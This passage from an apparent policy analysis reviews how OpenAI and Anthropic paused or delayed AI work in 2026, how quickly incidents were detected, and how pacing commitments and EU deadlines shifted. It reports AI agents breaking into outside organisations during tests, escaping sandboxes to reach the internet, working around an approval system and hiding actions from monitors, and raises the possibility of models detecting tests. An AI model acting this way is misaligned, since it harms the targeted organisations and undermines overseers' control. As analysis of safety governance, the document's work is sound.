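| February 2026: an OpenAI coding model might be High in cybersecurity | Safeguards before release | Treated the model as High | None, since the rating applied at launch |
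| From April 2026: Anthropic models break into real organisations during tests | No unconditional duty to pause | Disclosed the breaches; paused some tests and training | Up to three months or more before disclosure |
| July 2026: OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | No automatic pause for such an incident | Stopped risky internal work; paused some training for two weeks | About a week to trace the attack |
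| August 2026: Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity | Safeguards during development | Paused work on Astra that lacked them | About a day |
| September 2026: an OpenAI model in training reaches the internet | Pause the activity unless staff can dismiss the alert | Stopped the run and paused training of its most capable models for 11 days | 15 minutes to detect |
| September 2026: GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | Sufficiently low risk before release | Shelved the planned October release | None, since it acted before release |
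| November 2026: Anthropic raises its safety standards without an incident | No unconditional duty to pause | Delayed training of its next model by at least six weeks | Not applicable |

### Planned triggers and improvised pauses

The written triggers worked best when they were based on a model's capabilities. OpenAI's system card for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex describes the High rating as a precaution, so the company applied the safeguards before anyone had proved that the model needed them. It treated Astra the same way. On August 6, after a few days of test results, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability. The next day it announced this and paused the internal work that didn't meet its stricter security requirements.

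OpenAI did not determine that Astra was Critical until September 1. By then, experts had watched it find previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combine them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. If the rule had required proof, OpenAI could have kept working on a Critical model without the extra safeguards for another 25 days. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) calls the delay possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cybersecurity concerns.

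OpenAI improvised its response to the Hugging Face incident. Its framework based safeguards on what a model could do and required no special safeguards during development for models below the Critical level, but the problem in July was what its agents had done during a test. OpenAI immediately stopped its leading models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet, then reviewed the workloads one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. Shepparton News reports that the company didn't answer questions about when the two weeks began, so outsiders can't tell how soon after the incident the pause started.

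OpenAI then set a trigger for pausing activity, which it had lacked. It now aims for its monitoring system to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule is precautionary because uncertainty leads to a pause. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

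OpenAI used the new system in September, when a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the live internet. It stopped the run and went well beyond its rule by also pausing other training and internal use of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's explanation for restarting on October 1. OpenAI said it had set its own agents to attack its defences, and they had escaped their restricted environments and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. It repaired the flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming.

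As on the Colorado River, the trigger worked but the prepared response was too small. OpenAI could enlarge its response at once, without negotiating with seven states, but this left the length of the pause to its leaders' judgement at the time. Different leaders could have followed the same rule and stopped only one run.

OpenAI's rules for restarting are vaguer than its rules for stopping. The framework requires risks to be "sufficiently" minimised but gives no number. OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. It based its case for releasing Astra partly on two comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model:

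- In tests with prompts designed to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests. Sol refused 59%.
- In simulated tests that tempted the models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing a very hard task, Sol tried to do so in 56% of cases and Astra never did.

These are large improvements, but the remaining 8.5% of requests could be acceptable or alarming depending on how well the other layers of protection work, and the framework doesn't determine which. The clean result on the second test is also weaker evidence if Astra could detect that it was being tested.

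Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This is some of the better evidence that the requirements can affect a commercial decision, because OpenAI gave up a planned release before any public accident had forced it to.

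OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any leading-edge reinforcement learning run. The company admits that full safety cases, as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, are still an aspiration. If OpenAI keeps to these rules, it should have to improvise fewer of its future pauses.

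OpenAI went through a similar cycle on a smaller scale with a model designed to work for long periods. The model had learned to work around an approval system, so the company paused internal use of the model and turned its failures into new tests. Developers who learn this way can't guard against a kind of failure until it has happened once, so they depend on the first one being small enough to survive.

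### How long detection took

Adaptive plans depend on early detection. The 2026 incidents provide some real figures on this, although the developers didn't report them all in the same way.

According to OpenAI's August technical report, its agents attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13, and the company traced the attack to them on July 20. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on July 16, four days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions that OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government website. They reportedly did so in June, and OpenAI learned of it in August, which would be at least a month later.

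Anthropic was also slow. In July, Anadolu Agency reported that the company had disclosed that three of its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. Anthropic may have known about the break-ins before it told the public, so the disclosure date gives only an upper limit on how long it took to notice them.

Detection in September was far faster. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

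OpenAI also replayed the record of the July incident through its new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Staff are allowed half an hour to check an alert, so they would still have had more than a day to stop the attack. Before the incident, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every test and training run that used tools.

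The replay probably makes the system look better than it is. OpenAI built the system after studying this incident, and the agents in the recording couldn't change their behaviour in response to it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

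The fall in detection time from weeks to minutes in only two months is encouraging. But the figures leave out undetected incidents, which have the longest delays. After July, OpenAI searched its models' past activity and then informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. A planner estimating detection times would do better to use the delays found in such a search than the 15 minutes from one well-monitored run.

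### How far to trust the record

Nearly all the information about these cases comes from the companies that had the incidents. In a lawsuit filed against OpenAI in November 2026, California's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a loss of control. The state may be counting events that OpenAI considers minor, but if the number is roughly right, a table of the incidents that OpenAI chose to describe at length covers a small and possibly unusual share of the total.

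Outside evaluators help, but they depend on the companies for access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a lot of private information, then approved which of that information METR could publish. Readers can therefore trust what such a report contains more than anything they infer from what it omits.

Almost every case here also involves OpenAI or Anthropic. A developer that announced no pauses in 2026 may have had no serious incidents, missed them, or not disclosed them. Eight cases from two companies are too few to show which kind of trigger works best, and OpenAI's rules changed between the July incident and the September one.

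Nobody can observe what the companies would have done without their policies, either. OpenAI would surely have responded to the Hugging Face attack in some way. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom, who argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it hadn't paused. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reasons to avoid another scandal but also not to fall behind. The Astra case is the strongest evidence that a policy mattered, because OpenAI paused work as its Critical threshold required, before Astra had caused any known harm. But the attack a few weeks earlier had already made the company nervous about cybersecurity.

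### Commitments that depend on rivals

Anthropic had pledged in its earlier policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in the February 2026 rewrite. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

One reading is that Anthropic adapted to reality. GovAI thinks it is better on balance for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. The race models partly support this reading, because a developer that pauses alone against a rival certain to race often only gives up its lead. Governments may also plan badly if they count on a promise that a developer would break under pressure. GovAI adds that the overall effect will depend on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react.

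The other reading is that the policy eroded just as it began to matter. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for giving up its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. He also objected to a separate compliance framework, which he says does not bind the company's internal use of its models. Zvi recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei answered Calvin by listing costly choices the company had made, including delaying its Mythos model, filtering biological content very strictly and supporting export controls.

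Under the new condition, the pledge applies only to a developer with a significant lead, so it would lapse when developers are almost level. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, developers sacrifice the most safety when they know they are almost level. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei thinks the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If a few months doesn't count as a significant lead, the condition may rarely hold.

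Clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards if a rival goes ahead without them have a similar problem. Suppose a developer has four rivals, and each has an independent 10% chance in a given year of passing a dangerous threshold without safeguards. The chance that at least one does so is about 34%, which would be enough to release the developer from its commitment. If all five companies have the same clause, the least careful can set the standard for all of them. Mengesha accepts that such clauses are conditional and transparent, as he thinks good plans should be, but points out that they only loosen commitments. A developer could also promise to tighten its safeguards if its rivals did.

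Since Anthropic rewrote its policy, its conduct has fit the more charitable reading better than the policy's text does. In a late August post, it said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In November it postponed the next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard. Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work.

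Six weeks is a substantial delay in this industry. It is nearly half of a three-month lead, and about 12% to 23% of the six to 12 months by which Amodei thinks Chinese models generally trail American ones. Anthropic therefore made a real sacrifice that its policy didn't clearly require. But a rival couldn't have counted on that sacrifice beforehand, and conditional pacing works only if each side can predict what the other will do. The rewrite seems to have made the policy a more honest account of Anthropic's position, but less useful to a competitor deciding whether it is safe to slow down.

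### Calls for pacing, and what followed

In the summer of 2026, according to Axios, all the leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", but they agreed less on what pacing required. In mid-August OpenAI paused some of its work, while Anthropic maintained that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing means developers give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than delaying for a fixed period. This definition is sensible, but a developer with low standards could meet it without slowing down.

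On September 12 Amodei published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first proposal, and promised the evaluators the same level of access as its employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day that his company would match that commitment. The other two proposals required agreement from other parties, and no one made a comparable pledge on them.

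OpenAI signed its agreements with the four embedded evaluators on November 16. Apollo Research's team of six can publish unfavourable findings, although OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information. Zvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal messaging system, OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to, and none of them will check whether it follows its safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also called the arrangement a retreat. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, so it could still widen access.

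In their present form, these evaluators would do little to support a pacing agreement. Fudenberg and Koh had in mind evaluators who would reveal a company's internal progress, but the four assessments cover misbehaviour, monitoring and the quality of safety tests. A company could pass all four while developing AI faster than its rivals believed.

In October, OpenAI argued in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that pacing should combine collective action by developers with government measures that change their incentives. At the end of November, Amodei and OpenAI published more specific ideas within hours of each other. Amodei wants laws that require developers to assess risks before training and that let regulators block a release, or even internal training, if the danger is unacceptable. This would give control of some of the triggers to regulators, who don't profit from ignoring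 them.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes the proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They suggest shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and these limits could rise as safety methods improve. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before a model passed each set level. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

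OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments suggest that a precise limit could help. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains models make by reasoning in steps. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. Two companies could each believe they were under the limit and the other was over it.

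So far, neither company has made its pauses depend on the other's conduct. OpenAI says it paused without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards, and Anthropic says it decided on its delay independently of any incident. This is mildly encouraging, because it shows that companies in a close race will sometimes slow down without a guarantee that their rivals will too. But the pauses lasted between 11 days and several weeks, and OpenAI's came after frightening incidents, so they are weak evidence of whether either company would stop for a year while a rival kept going.

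### A legal deadline that moved

Governments can also postpone their triggers. The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, most of which were to begin on August 2, 2026. The National Law Review reports, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law took effect on July 27, six days before that deadline, and postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

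The case for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready, so starting on time might have produced a lot of paperwork and little safety. Critics could reply that lawmakers had years to prepare and gave way once the rules were about to cost companies money. Both accounts are plausible, as are similar accounts of Anthropic's rewrite, although the EU made its change through a public legislative process and Anthropic acted alone.

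A calendar date is a poor trigger for legal duties when the standards they depend on might be late. The European Commission's original proposal for the delay would have started the duties a set time after the standards were ready, with the new dates as the latest possible start. That was closer to an adaptive plan, though it would have made it harder for companies to know when to prepare. With fixed dates, the standards could again be late. A company that spent money to be ready for August 2026 gained no legal advantage over one that bet on a postponement, so both now have a reason to bet on another postponement.
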